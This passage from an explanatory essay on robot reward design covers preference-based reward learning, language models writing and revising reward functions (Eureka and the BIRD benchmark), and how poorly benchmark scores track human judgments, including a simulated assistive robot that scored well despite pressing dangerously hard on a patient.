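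All but one of the 31 people accepted at least one alternative to the routes that followed their rules most strictly. They chose the alternative in 44% of the comparisons. With the original rules, the robot's trips took 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long, a reduction of 14% in total time and about a third in the delay caused by the rules.

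People whose rules caused the longest delays gained the most, partly because the others had less delay to remove. First-time users gained more than people who had used the system before. But participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behavior stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10. Like the spreadsheet builders, they apparently did not notice how much delay their first attempts had caused.

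The study measured time, not whether the revised rules were better overall. Some rules may have kept the robot away from pedestrians for a good reason, and the robot's movements also became less predictable. The program initially treated every rule as very important and then relaxed rules in response to people's answers, so it could correct a rule that was too strict but could not add one that somebody had forgotten. Almost half the participants said they would have liked to change their rules during the comparisons, which suggests that looking at routes also gave them new ideas.

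*CRED* uses comparisons to learn a reward from scratch. It takes several possible sets of weights, plans the best route for each, and shows people the pair of routes whose comparison should be most informative. It also generates new settings, for example by changing a road's surface from grass to gravel. In the navigation part of its study with 25 people, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended one after six questions, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. Participants also rated its questions 6 out of 7 for ease, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other methods.

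These results are promising for such a small number of questions, but the lead over the next-best method in the tabletop task was not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the intended weights. They told participants to avoid asphalt and mentioned that grass might waste energy, then counted asphalt as two and a half times as bad as grass. A participant who considered grass worse than that would have lowered the correlation without making a mistake. The program also learned only the weights of terms the researchers had supplied, so it could not have added one they had left out.

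### How language models write rewards

Systems that use language models to write rewards mostly follow the same steps:

1. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes one or more reward functions.
2. A program checks that they run.
3. It trains an agent on each one.
4. It scores the agents with a task metric or asks another model to judge them from video.
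5. It keeps the best reward and sends the results to the language model, which revises the reward. The process then repeats.

This is the trial and error that nearly all the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues had used, but a language model takes the designer's place and does it much more thoroughly. In one round of a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards that all passed the checks. The agent trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

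An early success was *Eureka* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write rewards. Agents trained on these rewards did at least as well as agents trained on human-written ones in every task from one set of robot simulations and in 15 of 20 tasks from another. A person still had to supply the task metric. The system could try many rewards and keep whichever scored best on that metric, so some of its advantage may have come from the number of attempts.

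Many variations followed, and it was unclear which ones helped. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them under the same conditions. The researchers tested six published methods on up to 21 simulated robotics tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks, but the other methods' results were hard to tell apart.

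They also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- evaluating the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarizing the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether the agent succeeds at the task

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would expect fewer than one to look helpful by chance, so these four probably include real improvements. But many sensible-sounding ideas made little difference, including several of the researchers' own. The fourth choice also works only if someone has defined success correctly.

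The AI-written rewards were much closer than random rewards to the ones supplied with the tasks, but further revision did not generally bring them closer. The agents' performance was almost unrelated to how close the rewards were. *Eureka* had reported that its rewards correlated only weakly with human-written ones, and treated this as a sign that the model had discovered new principles of reward design. The weak correlation is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behavior.

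### Do high scores mean good behavior?

To check the benchmark's scores, two BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the agent had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behavior looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation | Average rating | Average score |
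|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies move or balance) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Assistax (a robot helps a patient) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgments were more favorable than the score. The robot's arm reached the patient and looked about right, but the raters often could not see whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgments were less favorable, because the score rewarded upright, forward movement that the raters did not consider walking or crawling. So the score was probably more accurate on Assistax, while the raters were probably more accurate on HumanoidBench. A developer could not tell which to trust from a low correlation alone.

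The figures are also imprecise. The Assistax correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.76, and nearly all the HumanoidBench ratings were so low that a high correlation was unlikely. The evidence about naturalness is clearer. Of 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips, 70 were the lowest possible, and even the nine high-scoring agents described earlier looked unnatural.

While scratching a simulated patient's itch, an assistive robot pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. It still scored well on the reward supplied with the task, even though that reward included contact force. This may be because the reward adds up 1,000 steps, so a brief but dangerous push makes little difference to the total. The robot scored low on a separate reward based on human preferences.

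### Which errors are left?

Language models seem mostly able to write code that runs and rewards roughly the right thing. During development, the BIRD researchers checked whether about 600 AI-written rewards scored an expert's run higher than random movement. Every one passed, so they dropped the check. The models also take over tuning the weights, which makes up most of the later revisions.

This process would probably have caught P25's mistake. An agent that drinks forever is never fed, so it would score zero on any layout where drinking forever earned the most reward, and the program would try another reward. Nobody would have to add up the rewards for the walk to the food. But this relies on the correct metric that came with P25's task, and the program would still have to test the agent with food and water in opposite corners.

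Without such a metric, designers can make errors in the task description instead. People usually describe what a robot should achieve and leave out much of how it should do it. Someone who asks a robot to scratch an itch may not think to add that it should be gentle. The BIRD researchers found that some of their own task descriptions were inaccurate. AI-written rubrics also often miss requirements that the instructions only imply.

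Designers can have a model watch and judge the agent instead of writing a metric, and this can work fairly well. A method that ranked rewards only by a model's judgments came second overall in BIRD. But the judge was least accurate for the best agents. For agents with high scores, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. This is a serious weakness because the judge is meant to pick the best agent. At one point it also rated clips in which the camera did not show whether the robot had succeeded, which the researchers discovered only when people looked at the clips.

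People who review the judge's work therefore need to see information such as contact forces and speeds, as well as video. Checking only the clips they feel unsure about would not be enough. In BIRD, raters' low-confidence ratings were no less accurate than their medium-confidence ones, although the differences were small and uncertain.

None of this would reliably have saved Alice's robot from the lava. A language model might add a lava penalty without being asked, since its training data probably included text about lava destroying robots. But the penalty would make no difference on Alice's test ground, so a later revision could remove it without anyone noticing until the robot reached lava.
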